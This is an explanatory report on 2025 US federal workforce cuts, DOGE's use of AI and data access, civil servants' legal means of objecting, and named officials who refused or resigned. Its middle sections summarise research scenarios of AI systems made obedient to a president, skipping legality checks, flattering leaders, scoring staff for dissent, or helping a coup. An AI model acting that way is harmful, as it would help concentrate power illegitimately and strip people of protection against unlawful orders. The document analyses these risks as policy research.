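# US Federal AI Adoption and Workforce Cuts in 2025: Did AI Replace Officials Who Might Object?

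## Who runs the federal government and how its officials can object

In 2025 the United States government lost roughly a tenth of its civilian workforce. During the same months it used artificial intelligence to review staff, contracts, grants and regulations, gave chatbots to many of the remaining employees, and signed agreements with leading AI companies at almost no cost. Some critics feared that software was replacing officials who could have refused an improper order or resigned over it. Supporters answered that elected leaders were finally getting control of a workforce that had been too slow to act and too hard to dismiss. Judging this dispute requires knowing who these officials were in January 2025 and what they could lawfully do if they thought an order was wrong.

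### Career officials and political appointees

The federal government had 2,313,216 civilian employees in September 2024, the last count before Donald Trump returned to office, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *A guide to federal workforce data*. The figure leaves out the Postal Service, most of the intelligence agencies, and most people who work for Congress and the courts. Apart from the extra workers hired for each census, the total had stayed between 1.8 and 2.4 million for 60 years, PBS News reported in *Trump has moved to slash the federal government*.

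Nearly all of these people are career officials, whom agencies hire on merit and cannot dismiss without cause, and who stay when presidents change. They work under political appointees, whom the president or the president's team chooses and can usually dismiss at will. According to the Center for Effective Government at the University of Chicago, there have been about 4,000 appointees at any given time since 1980, or about one for every 580 employees. The Center puts the number who need the Senate's approval at 1,340, while Jones and Condreay, writing about the government's directory of senior posts, put it at about 1,200. The Senior Executive Service ranks between the appointees and everyone else. It consists of senior managers who run major programs and turn appointees' decisions into instructions for the staff.

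This arrangement goes back to 1883. Before then, federal jobs were mostly patronage, according to the Congressional Research Service's legal overview *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024). In 1881 a man who had failed to get such a job assassinated President James Garfield, and two years later Congress passed the Pendleton Act, which introduced competitive examinations for entry. The act contained very little about firing. Protection against dismissal came in stages, and the modern version dates from the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. An agency that wants to remove a career official who has served long enough to qualify must give notice, and the official can appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, an independent body that works much like a court. The 1978 act also created the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates retaliation and other forbidden treatment of staff.

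### The offices at the center

Most federal work happens inside the departments, but a few central bodies control how departments spend, hire and buy. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, has the widest reach. Riccard, Brass and Schwemle (2023), in *Office of Management and Budget (OMB)*, describe its main jobs as preparing the president's budget, reviewing agencies' significant regulations, clearing their draft legislation and testimony, and overseeing procurement and information technology. They also note that OMB's statutory duties to Congress can conflict with its role as the president's agent.

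The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) sets federal employment rules and keeps the workforce data. It also helps agencies carry out a reduction in force, the formal name for a federal layoff. Rules determine whom the agency must keep first. OPM's *Reductions in Force* lists, among OPM's services, software that draws up the "retention register" for a layoff using records that include veterans' preference, length of service and performance ratings. The General Services Administration (GSA) buys goods, buildings and technology for the rest of the government. It had published a guide to AI for other agencies' managers.

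The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a new cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led in practice until May 2025. Despite its name, it was never a department. Trump created it on January 20, 2025 by an executive order, *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025). The order renamed an existing White House technology unit, the United States Digital Service, and added a temporary organization due to end on July 4, 2026. Each agency head had 30 days to set up a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a team lead, an engineer, a human resources specialist and an attorney. Agency heads also had to give DOGE "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, software and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. On paper, the teams only advised. The order did not change agency heads' legal authority, so they still had the power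 to fire people and cancel contracts.

### What an official can do with an order

A career official may receive an order that looks unlawful, or one that looks lawful but harmful. Federal law protects objections to illegality and serious abuse much better than objections to bad policy.

The mildest way for an official to object is to argue. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 forbids retaliation against employees who disclose what they reasonably believe to be a breach of a law, rule or regulation, an abuse of authority, serious mismanagement or waste of public money, or a major and specific threat to people's health or safety. Since Congress amended the act in 2012, officials can make a disclosure aloud, even to the supervisor whose conduct they are reporting. The Congressional Research Service notes that they can also disclose a potential violation if it is "real and immediate". Telling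 a supervisor that a plan would break the law can therefore be protected. Saying only that the plan is a mistake generally isn't, because the act excludes complaints about policy decisions that lawfully exercise discretion, unless they reveal one of the listed abuses. Open disagreement is still an ordinary part of the job. OPM's director, Scott Kupor, accepted this in February 2026 but objected to staff who "actively thwart or undermine" an administration's priorities, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (2026).

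An official who is unsure whether an order is lawful can ask for a written legal opinion, usually from the agency's own lawyers. This leaves a record and requires someone to sign their name to the claim that the order is lawful. The 1989 act does not list such a request as protected, but one that explains why the order seems illegal would probably qualify as a disclosure. Independent advice is harder to get. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Your Rights as a Federal Employee* (2026) warns that the office may not advise on the merit of a complaint. Brookings' *The third option for federal employees faced with illegal orders* (2025) points out that an official facing an immediate order seldom has the time or money to hire a lawyer.

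Delay is the most contested form of objection, partly because it is hard to tell from ordinary care. Checking a statute or asking for a missing signature slows an order down, but may be exactly what the job requires. Officials can also take the same steps merely to stall an order until it is too late to carry out, and no whistleblower provision protects delay as such. Critics of the civil service complain most about this stalling. *Tales From the Swamp*, published by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, grants that most career employees carry out elected officials' policies diligently. But it argues that a "significant minority" do not, and that employees who are so hard to fire exercise federal power without enough democratic accountability.

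An official can also refuse an order outright. Federal employees once worked under a general policy of "obey first, grieve later", which the 1989 act rejected, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Follow the Rules Act*, a report on a later bill. The 1989 act barred retaliation against an employee for refusing an order that would require breaking "a law". Timothy Rainey, who helped oversee a State Department contract, refused his supervisor's order to tell the contractor to rehire a subcontractor it had dropped, because he believed the order would violate the federal procurement regulation. He said that he lost his contract duties for refusing. In 2016 a federal appeals court ruled against him, holding that "a law" meant a statute, not a regulation. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Follow the Rules Act* (2017) gives the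 case as the reason for new legislation. Congress' *Follow the Rules Act* (2017) became law in June 2017 and extended the protection to orders that would violate a "rule, or regulation".

Refusing an order remains riskier than disclosing wrongdoing. Whistleblowers need only a reasonable belief that something is wrong, even if they turn out to be mistaken. The clause on refusal lacks that wording and covers an order that "would require" a violation. The Senate committee wrote that reasonable belief ought to be enough, but left the phrase out of the bill. Protection for an employee who refuses therefore depends on a later ruling, and Gotbaum and O'Keefe (2026), in *When told to break the law, must feds just follow orders?*, stress that bodies such as the Merit Systems Protection Board make the final decision. The board can order reinstatement, back pay and legal fees, but this can take months,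 and many employees cannot afford to wait. Brookings also found that even some lawyers who represent federal workers did not know the right to refuse existed.

Officials are best protected when they report the matter to someone outside the chain of command. They can go to the agency's inspector general (an internal watchdog), the Office of Special Counsel, or Congress, with which federal employees have had a statutory right to communicate since 1912. The Special Counsel can require the head of the agency to investigate the reported wrongdoing and then reviews the result, but does not investigate the wrongdoing itself. If the agency punishes the official, the Special Counsel investigates the retaliation. If it drops the case, or 120 days pass, the official can go to the Merit Systems Protection Board without the Special Counsel, and from there to a federal court. The official must show that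 the disclosure was a contributing factor in the punishment. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 excludes large groups, including employees of the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency, for whom Congress wrote separate rules, and anyone in a post of a "policy-determining" or "policy-making" character.

The last option is to resign in protest, which means leaving a post openly to avoid carrying out an order or to warn others about it. Any official can do this, including political appointees, who often have no other way to refuse. The law offers little recourse to those who resign. Former employees can still bring a claim over retaliation they suffered on the job, but someone who left voluntarily has ordinarily suffered no official action that the board could reverse. The order also stays in force for whoever holds the post next.

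These protections applied in January 2025, but they have since become weaker for senior staff. On the day he created DOGE, Trump revived a 2020 plan for a class of career posts without job protection, now called Schedule Policy/Career. OPM estimated that it might cover 50,000 people, about 2% of the workforce, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Holds Broad Power Over Which Federal Jobs Lose Protections* (2026). The order that Trump signed in June 2026 covered about 8,000 senior posts. In its *Fact Sheet* (2026), the White House presents the change as a matter of public accountability, and promises that hiring will stay nonpartisan and that agencies will disregard political affiliation in removals. But people in these posts can no longer appeal a dismissal to the board, and their whistleblower complaints go to their own agency's general counsel instead of the Special Counsel, as Defense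 One (2026) reported. They probably also lose the enforceable right to refuse, because it is in the same section of the US Code as the whistleblower protections, and that section expressly excludes policy-making posts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026).

The agencies that handle officials' complaints and appeals have also lost independence. In 2025 the administration moved to dismiss the leaders of both the Special Counsel's office and the board. The Supreme Court has since held, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, that with few exceptions a president may fire the heads of independent agencies at will. Gotbaum and O'Keefe note that the ruling doesn't give anyone the right to order an illegal act. However, an official who refuses such an order may now be appealing to people the president can replace.

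### Language models, prompts and federal AI before 2025

A language model is an AI system that reads and writes text, the kind behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Its developer trains it to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous quantity of writing, adjusting its internal numbers to improve the predictions, and then trains it further to follow instructions. These instructions are called the prompt, which can be a single line or many pages and can include a document to work on. An official might paste in a grant application and ask for a summary, or ask for a one-word answer on whether the application meets a certain rule. Both tasks use the same model with a different prompt, so a person who cannot program can put it to a new use in minutes.

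Little of the AI that federal agencies had at the start of 2025 was that flexible. Since Trump signed an order in December 2020, agencies have had to list their unclassified uses of AI. In *AI in Action*, Martorana (2025), writing as the government's chief information officer, reported more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1,700* put the previous year's count at 757. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, give the total as more than 2,000, which may include late submissions, since OMB kept accepting updates. Both totals are undercounts because the instructions for OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) left out the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and most research. They also count projects, including planned ones, and don't measure how heavily anyone used them.

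About 46% of the listed uses were internal support, such as finance, personnel, procurement and cybersecurity. Many of the tools were built for one job. The disaster agency FEMA used AI to help assess damage, the Medicare agency used it to look for fraudulent billing, and the Veterans Benefits Administration used a system that flagged suspicious changes to the bank accounts where veterans receive payments. Roughly 13% of the uses could affect people's rights or safety, and the Biden administration required safeguards for these in advance. Martorana wrote that agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80% of them by December 2024. For nearly half of the uses that affected rights, people could contest the outcome or choose a human alternative.

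The GAO, Congress's auditor, examined 11 agencies and found that their listed uses of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024 (*Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies*, 2025). GSA and OPM had reported none in 2023. More than half of the 282 uses in 2024 were still ideas, or systems that agencies were buying or building.

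## The argument that AI staff would weaken a check on presidents

On February 10, 2025, three weeks after Trump's inauguration, The Atlantic published an essay on DOGE by Schneier and Sanders, a security technologist and a data scientist. It opened with a Washington Post report that Musk's team was running sensitive government data through AI programs to look for spending to cut. An unnamed official tracking the team told the Post that the ultimate aim was to replace "the human workforce with machines". The essay's larger argument, which lawyers and AI researchers developed over the next year and a half, doesn't depend on whether that official was right.

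### Why orders need willing people

A president can do very little alone. Schneier and Sanders point out that executive orders often have no real effect until they change what public servants do, and that the number and continuity of those servants act as "ballast" against sudden change. Harry Truman predicted in 1952 that his successor, the former general Dwight Eisenhower, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders and "nothing will happen." The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, once a junior lawyer in the Justice Department, cited Truman's remark in an October 2025 lecture, *The Unitary Artificial Executive*. He argued that civil servants have so much autonomy mainly because nobody can supervise millions of people, and much less because of any formal powers they hold.

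Presidents depend on subordinates to carry out their orders, and subordinates can refuse. *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026), a research agenda by scholars associated with the Institute for Law & AI, lists several reasons they might. The law protects them if they refuse to break it, a later administration might prosecute them if they comply, and they have moral and political commitments of their own. Subordinates can also disclose wrongdoing, as employees and officers did when they exposed the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government ‘for the People’?* (Goodwin and Salem, 2026) cites a more recent case, in which a career official's disclosure drew attention to the first Trump administration's attempt to withhold military aid from Ukraine, which led to impeachment.

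Political appointees, as well as career officials, sometimes refuse a president's orders. The leaders of the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service declined to use the Nixon White House's "enemies list" as a basis for audits. Nixon could have fired them, according to Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026), but they believed they had an independent duty to the law. In *President Trump and the Shallow State*, Pfiffner (2022) concluded that the most visible resistance to Trump's directives in his first term came from his own appointees. This complicates any argument about AI, because if much of the resistance comes from appointees, a president can remove it without software by appointing more compliant people.

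On this argument, a language model can do officials' work without sharing their reasons to refuse, because it has no job to lose and no fear of future prosecution. O'Keefe and colleagues expect that, unless the law requires otherwise, developers will optimize the government's AI to obey its superiors, and ultimately the president. They also expect these systems not to blow the whistle, because engineers will have to build them to protect government secrets. Officials who know this may hand their most controversial work to AI.

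Schneier and Sanders were more concerned with how fast a leader could redirect an automated agency. Changing what tens of thousands of employees do means persuading or replacing them, which is slow and public. Changing what a model does may take one edit to its prompt. In their examples, an edit could make an automated welfare program favor one group over another, or change whom an immigration agency investigates first. Written law always leaves gaps, which officials fill with their own judgement. That discretion is now spread across many people, including career officials who usually outlast the president. Automation would move it to whoever controls the prompt. Schneier and Sanders did not claim that this had already happened. They described the firings of 2025 as a purge of people, and thought it might be the last time a president needed one to redirect the government.

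A leader with such systems therefore needs fewer willing people. The most extreme version of this conclusion is in *AI-Enabled Coups*, an April 2025 report from Forethought, a research group that studies advanced AI. According to the report, even dictators depend on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to run the state, but AI could replace them with a workforce "singularly loyal" to one person. In one of the report's invented scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems into every part of the executive branch. The systems put presidential directives first and make only minimal checks on legality. The press protests, but the courts let the plan proceed. Officials resign, but this has no effect because the president was replacing the staff anyway.

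The two groups of researchers disagree about how obedient AI would be if nobody intervened. Forethought does not expect it to be slavishly loyal by default, since government systems would attract scrutiny and pressure to make them follow the law. It fears that leaders would push for loyalty anyway and would get it in a war or other emergency. O'Keefe and colleagues see no reason to expect AI to disobey unless legislators require it to. On either view, people can choose how obedient to make the systems.

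### How capable the AI would have to be

Forethought's report concerns AI that did not yet exist, so it can't serve as an account of what DOGE was doing in spring 2025. It assumes systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as strategic planning, public administration and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. The report states that all the risks it describes depend on AI "much more advanced" than existed in April 2025, though it notes that many researchers and industry leaders thought such AI plausible within five or ten years.

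Rozenshtein's argument requires far less advanced AI, only tools that existed in 2025 or would within a few years. His lecture covers five ways AI could strengthen presidents. Four extend what presidents can do, for instance through mass surveillance or automated propaganda. The fifth would give them more control over their own staff. Under the theory of the unitary executive, the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to direct everyone who exercises it. Rozenshtein argues that presidents could never do this in practice, whatever the courts held, and that AI could make it possible.

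Under Rozenshtein's method, engineers would train a model, which he called "TrumpGPT", on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies would then run their memos and recommendations through it to see whether they matched the president's priorities. The model could produce a presidential "opinion" on wetland permits or organic labels, which no president has time to think about. Aides would regularly show the president a sample of its decisions and correct the model where it had drifted.

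In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation recorded in December 2025, the law professor Jack Goldsmith asked Rozenshtein whether AI would replace officials or control the ones who stayed. Rozenshtein said it would do both. Career officials who stayed would have to clear each decision with a model, which he compared to an oracle. Where AI replaced officials, a model might score every asylum application, and a president could set it to reject or accept nearly everyone. Officials who objected to a blanket rejection could not block it by refusing to sign, because the applications would no longer need their signatures.

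Goldsmith doubted that a model could learn a president's wishes reliably. He cited a second US strike on a suspected drug boat in September 2025. Trump said afterwards that he would not have wanted it, but Rozenshtein guessed that Trump would have, as long as it caused him no trouble. Rozenshtein conceded that Trump's preferences are unstable and that AI would add little in such prominent cases. He expected it to matter in the thousands of obscure decisions that no appointee is watching, where the model only has to follow the president better than current staff do. Goldsmith also asked what would happen to deliberation, in which officials raise facts the president didn't know. Rozenshtein called the need for it an empirical question. That seems too quick, because an objection often contains information as well as resistance, and a model trained to reproduce the president's existing views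 would provide neither.

Finally, Goldsmith doubted whether the US government was competent enough to build any of this within three to five years. Rozenshtein largely agreed about the complete scheme, but thought individual tasks such as asylum scoring were already feasible. He added that even a 10 percent more powerful president would be "a massively big deal" for people who study executive power.

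*The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (DiNapoli, 2026), written by a US Army lawyer in a personal capacity, argues that Rozenshtein has the direction wrong. DiNapoli expects the larger change to come from information flowing up to a single model in the Oval Office, with separate AI agents drawing on classified and unclassified data. Such a model would mainly compete with advisers. DiNapoli warns that if it flattered the president, it could create an echo chamber at the top of the government. It would then displace the person who brings the president bad news, while the officials who carry out orders might all keep their jobs.

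*Anatomy of an AI Coup* (Salvaggio, 2025), which appeared a day before the Atlantic essay, requires the least of the AI. Salvaggio, a researcher and artist, argued that the AI didn't have to work, as long as it looked like a plausible rival to human decision-makers for long enough to push them out. He argued that once a manager has claimed that "AI can do it", people stop asking whether a job should go and start asking how the AI would perform. As evidence, he quoted a GSA technology director who had told his staff that a shrinking government was a "huge opportunity for technology and automation". The remark shows that one official connected automation with a smaller government, but not that anyone cut a job because of the promise that AI could do it.

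### The case for presidential control

Supporters of the administration draw the opposite conclusion from the same facts about resistance. Voters choose a president, but the president's few appointees depend on career staff whom they can seldom dismiss. OPM's director, Kupor (2026), writes in the essay *I am a Stalwart, and I want my reward* that agencies dismissed only about 3,000 employees past their probation for poor performance or misconduct in the 2023 fiscal year. Voters can replace a president whose actions they dislike, but they have no comparable way to remove a senior career official who quietly delays the policies they voted for. Kupor accepts that most civil servants execute the law faithfully, but argues that the rest can resist "secure in the knowledge" that nothing will happen to them.

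OPM's *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026), the rule that removed job protection from some senior career posts, sets out the official case for presidential control over career staff. OPM argues that Congress has written so much law that presidents must delegate authority under hundreds of thousands of separate provisions, and that neither they nor their agency heads can easily check how career staff use it. The rule cites James Madison's description of a chain in which every officer, down to the lowest, depends on the president, and the president depends on the community. Of the public comments on the rule, 94% opposed it, although people who comment on a personnel regulation are not a representative sample of the electorate.

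Most of the resistance that supporters complain about is not refusal to break the law. The America First Policy Institute describes career lawyers at the National Labor Relations Board who gave appointees misleading legal analyses, citing only the cases that supported the lawyers' own position. It also describes lawyers at the Environmental Protection Agency who failed to tell appointees about major cases, leaving them to follow the agency's litigation through public court filings. These are one side's accounts, but if they are accurate, a manager in any organization would want to stop this conduct, and few defenders of the civil service would want to defend it.

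Musk presented DOGE as an answer to this problem. In the Oval Office on February 11, 2025, he asked "what meaning does democracy actually have?" if the bureaucracy is in charge, according to The Irish Times' *Unelected Musk holds court in Trump’s Oval Office* (2025). He told the Fox News host Sean Hannity that one of DOGE's biggest functions was making sure presidential orders "are actually carried out", according to Legal Insurrection's *Elon Musk* (2025). He also described his role as technology support. Kupor's remedy is instead to make senior officials easier to dismiss, and his essay doesn't mention AI.

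At least one supporter has recommended something close to the mechanism that the critics describe. James Rogan, a former foreign service officer, argued in the Washington Examiner opinion article *AI can help fix America's quasi-deep state* that Trump could use AI to shrink the workforce and ensure that the remaining employees were loyal to the president's policies and carried them out. Rogan also wanted those employees to be better paid and chosen on merit, as in Singapore.

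When Rozenshtein compared AI-enabled control to dictatorship, Goldsmith asked why it would be one if the president had won an election and the law constrained the AI. Presidents since Thomas Jefferson have tried to bring the bureaucracy under control. The critics concede much of the case for AI staff. Schneier and Sanders accept that AI could in theory let new leaders act quickly on their voters' wishes, and O'Keefe and colleagues include some who want AI to have an expansive role in government. Rozenshtein expects faster service and less bias, and notes that an automated system could treat identical cases identically, which human officials often fail to do.

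### Whether elections and the law would be enough

Rozenshtein answered Goldsmith by imagining the same power in the hands of the other party's president. Policy would swing much further at each election, and people who welcomed the control under one president might regret it under the next. He also questioned whether the president alone expresses what voters want. On another view, a balance between the president, Congress and the permanent staff expresses it better, and the friction that slows presidents down is, as Rozenshtein said in the lecture, "a feature, not a bug". Schneier and Sanders add that a president who commands AI agents could more easily subvert what Congress intended when it passed a law. Rozenshtein admitted to Goldsmith that at this point the dispute becomes an older one about democracy and the presidency, which facts about AI will not settle.

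Goldsmith also assumes that the law constrains the AI. Researchers have proposed "law-following AI", which would refuse unlawful instructions as chatbots already refuse some dangerous ones. Rozenshtein told Goldsmith it was far from obvious how to build it. Forethought asks what such a system should do when authorities disagree about what is legal, or when it lacks the context to judge. A career official in that position can ask for a written opinion or take the question to an inspector general. Designers could give AI similar options, and O'Keefe and colleagues want research into systems that report abuses to Congress or comply automatically with court orders. Congress would probably have to require such features, however, and a president could veto the bill.

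Developers can also act without waiting for Congress, by training their models to refuse. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, makes nearly the same argument as the critics. People who tried to seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and advanced AI could make those others unnecessary. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to regard itself as one of the "many hands" and refuse to help, even if the request comes from Anthropic. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review essay, observes that this is a form of conscientious objection that people normally reserve for soldiers, doctors and others with genuine moral commitments.

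A refusal of this kind would have drawbacks for both sides. Anthropic's resolve was the obstacle when the Defense Department wanted fewer limits on its use of Claude, and Goodwin and Salem find it alarming that the obstacle wasn't a law. They want Congress to set the limits and career officials to warn it of new problems. Someone who shares Kupor's view could object just as strongly, because the power to refuse would have passed from officials to a company whose staff are also unelected and unaccountable to voters.

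Some conservatives have also come to distrust automation. The Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026) accepts Trump's view that the bureaucracy is slow, unaccountable and nearly impossible to fire, but raises concerns about how fast it is being automated. The article cites the government's April 2026 inventory, which lists 3,611 uses of AI. Agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of them, and they classed 445 as high-impact, meaning the AI can shape a decision with legal or material consequences for someone. Like the earlier inventories, this one doesn't show whether any system took over an official's work. In May 2026, O'Keefe and colleagues wrote that AI had "yet to fundamentally transform" how the executive branch works.

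### Four things that could have happened

An agency can lose staff and buy AI in the same year without replacing one with the other. When an official who might have objected is no longer in a position to do so, AI may have played any of three roles, or none.

AI may be doing the departed official's work, as imagined in the Atlantic essay and Forethought's scenario. Showing this would require evidence that the office still issues the same decisions or documents, and records that an AI system now produces them rather than a colleague, contractor or appointee. A purchase order or an official's announcement about automation would not be enough, and a growing backlog would suggest that nobody is doing the work. The task must also be one where an objection could have mattered, which rules out work such as transcribing meetings.

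Alternatively, people may still give the orders but rely on AI output instead of the judgement of career staff. An appointee might ask a model which contracts to cancel, then sign the cancellations without consulting the officials who manage them. The best evidence of this would be the prompts and outputs, together with emails or sworn testimony about how long the signers spent on each case and how often they overruled the model. A formal rule that a human must check the output before it takes effect (a "human in the loop") proves little on its own. Goodwin and Salem cite research in which people tended to trust AI recommendations over human judgement even when they knew the AI might be wrong. Checking also takes expertise, and The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* warns that agencies weakened by mass layoffs will find oversight harder.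 If the signers had already made up their minds, though, the model only supplied a justification and did not replace anyone's judgement.

Officials may also use AI to identify or monitor people who are likely to object. Rozenshtein pointed to reports that DOGE had used a language model on employees' emails about their work, and argued that a system able to judge whether a job was critical could also assess "tone, sentiment, loyalty, or dissent". He later told Goldsmith that he was relying on public reporting and didn't know how far DOGE had got. A system's ability to detect dissent is not evidence that anyone used it that way. Proof would require documents or testimony showing that officials searched for dissent or scored staff on it, and that they dismissed, transferred or investigated people as a result. Fear of monitoring could silence people even if no monitoring existed, but the cause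 would then be rumor rather than AI.

Finally, objectors may leave without AI playing any part. They resign, accept an offer to leave or are dismissed, and someone else signs the order. Resignation letters, dismissal notices and the successor's name would show this, especially if the office had no relevant AI at the time. Presidents could do this long before language models existed, so it is the sensible default explanation, and the other three need positive evidence.

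Dates also matter, because an agency can move from one of these situations to another. If officials left in March over an order that a human successor carried out, and the agency adopted a chatbot in September to cover the staff shortage, AI did not remove the officials who objected to that order, but it might still reduce the number of people who could object to the next one.

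## Officials who refused or resigned in 2025 and who replaced them

In the best-documented refusals of 2025, the administration got its way by finding another person to do the work. No known replacement was a language model. Ordinary software played some part, because most of the disputes were about who could use a government database. At the IRS, software nearly made an official's refusal irrelevant.

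### David Lebryk and the Treasury's payments

David Lebryk was the senior career official at the Treasury and, for eight days in January, its acting secretary. He oversaw the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which pays most of the government's bills, more than $5 trillion a year. The agency that owes the money certifies each payment before the bureau sends it.

On January 24, Daniel Katz, chief of staff to the incoming secretary, Scott Bessent, asked for a pause on payments from a health division of USAID, the foreign aid agency. Four days earlier, Trump had ordered a halt to foreign development aid. Katz also wanted access to the payment system for Tom Krause, a software executive who led DOGE's team at the Treasury. Lebryk replied that he didn't believe the Treasury had "the legal authority to stop an authorized payment certified by an agency", and copied in a department lawyer. He suggested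 that the State Department rescind and review the payments itself, which would carry less legal risk. Krause answered that Lebryk might also face liability for refusing.

This account of the emails comes from an unnamed source quoted by Polantz and Mattingly in *Musk associates sought to use critical Treasury payment system*. Lebryk later confirmed the substance in an interview with NPR, *Federal employee of the year awarded to retired Treasury Department official* (2025). He called the request unwise and illegal, and said "my answer was no." Nobody fired him, but it was clear to him that he had to go, and he announced his departure on January 31. The Treasury told NPR that he had mischaracterized the events but did not explain how.

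Bessent delegated Lebryk's former duties to Tom Krause on February 5. Krause had no previous government experience, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Treasury Department was warned DOGE access to payments marked an insider threat* (2025). Krause (2025) testified in *Declaration of Thomas H. Krause* that the foreign aid review had already started on January 31. His team and the bureau checked incoming payment files for foreign aid account codes before the paying agency certified the files. They sent any matches to the State Department and asked it to decide within one business day. By February 11 they had flagged two sets of payments. The State Department cleared one, and the agency that had requested the other canceled it.

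Lebryk's refusal therefore caused a delay of about a week. It may also have changed the method. Krause swore that the bureau had never held back a certified payment, the step Lebryk had called illegal, and the State Department was doing the review, as Lebryk had proposed. Krause didn't credit him with any of this. The software in the new process only matched codes against a list, and officials at the State Department or the paying agency made the decisions.

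DOGE wanted the access to stop money flowing to USAID, according to two people familiar with the matter cited by Fortune (2025), although the Treasury had given lawmakers assurances about its purpose. Lebryk's worries about access were partly borne out. According to GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), one DOGE employee could view, copy and print data in three payment systems, and for about a day the bureau mistakenly let him alter data in one of them. GAO found no sign that he had changed anything, but he sent unencrypted payment information to a DOGE team at another agency without approval. The bureau had fully implemented only five of the 14 security controls that GAO checked.

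### Danielle Sassoon and the Adams prosecutors

On February 10, Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, ordered the federal prosecutors' office in Manhattan to drop its corruption case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. Bove, who had been one of Trump's defense lawyers, wrote that he had not assessed the evidence. He argued that the timing of the charges and the conduct of a former US attorney had tainted the case, and that the prosecution was keeping Adams from helping with immigration enforcement. He wanted a dismissal "without prejudice", which would let the department bring the charges again.

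Danielle Sassoon, who had been running the office for three weeks, refused. She had clerked for the conservative Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia and was an unlikely opponent of a Republican administration. In a letter to Attorney General Pam Bondi, *Resignation Letter of Danielle Sassoon* (2025), she wrote that she could not make either argument in good faith. She described Adams's position as an improper offer to help with immigration enforcement in exchange for dismissing his case. She asked for a meeting and offered to resign if Bondi would not reconsider.

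Bove accepted her resignation the next day. In his letter, he told her she had forgotten her oath by assuming she could interpret the Constitution in a way that went against an elected president's policies. He also defended the order as resting on "well-founded concerns" about weaponization and election interference. He put two of the case's prosecutors on leave and transferred it to Washington. Five lawyers connected with the Public Integrity Section, the department's corruption unit, resigned that day. Hagan Scotten, one of the Manhattan prosecutors, resigned around February 14. Michigan Public (2025) counted his resignation as the seventh.

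On February 14, Bove reportedly gave the unit's remaining lawyers an hour to decide who would file the motion, and one of them agreed. The motion reached the court that evening, signed by Bove; Antoinette Bacon, a supervisor in the criminal division; and Edward Sullivan, a senior lawyer in the corruption unit. The department still needed lawyers willing to sign the motion, even though a language model could easily have drafted it.

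Seven resignations had delayed the filing by at most four days, but they had more influence afterward. Outside groups submitted the letters to the court with their own briefs, and Judge Dale Ho drew on the letters at length. In *Opinion and Order*, Ho (2025) dismissed the case on April 2 "with prejudice", so the department could not use the threat of reviving it to influence the mayor. Ho called the first of Bove's reasons "not just thin, but pretextual", and wrote of the second that "everything here smacks of a bargain". Adams and his lawyers denied any bargain. Ho also concluded that he could not make the department prosecute Adams, so the refusals helped expose how the case ended but didn't keep it alive. The Associated Press (2025) reported that the court had also released prosecutors' text messages and a blunter draft of Sassoon's letter in March.

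### Disputes over personal data

Michelle King, who had worked at the Social Security Administration for decades, left her post as acting commissioner in mid-February after a dispute over DOGE's access to the agency's records. King did not publish a letter, and the fullest account comes from a sworn declaration by her acting chief of staff, Tiffany Flick, who described pressure to give a DOGE engineer broad access quickly. Trump passed over the agency's senior executives and replaced King with Leland Dudek, a manager who worked on fraud prevention. Dudek said the agency had just put him on leave for helping DOGE.

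Dudek was a career official himself. Career status protects officials who object, but not all of them will, and in a large agency an administration may need only one who disagrees with the objectors. The courts delayed DOGE for longer than King had. A federal judge restricted its access to personal records on March 20, and the Supreme Court lifted the restrictions 11 weeks later, on June 6.

Twenty-one technologists resigned together on February 25 from the former US Digital Service, which Trump had turned into part of DOGE. In a joint letter to the White House chief of staff, they refused to use their skills to compromise government systems, endanger Americans' data or dismantle public services. They objected to DOGE's work as a whole, so there was no single order for someone else to carry out. DOGE had already laid off about 40 of their colleagues, and its remaining staff and new recruits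 continued the work. Musk dismissed the group as Democratic holdovers who would have lost their jobs anyway. The letter made their reasons public, but there is no evidence that it delayed DOGE's work.

At the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the administration bypassed the official in charge. On April 7, Bessent and the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, signed an agreement that let immigration authorities ask for the addresses of people they were trying to deport. Within a day or so, Melanie Krause, the acting IRS commissioner, decided to leave through the government's mass resignation offer. Press reports, citing unnamed officials, linked her decision to the agreement, but she did not protest publicly, so her departure is the weakest example of a refusal here. Gary Shapley, an IRS agent, replaced her for a few days, and then Michael Faulkender, the deputy Treasury secretary, took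 over.

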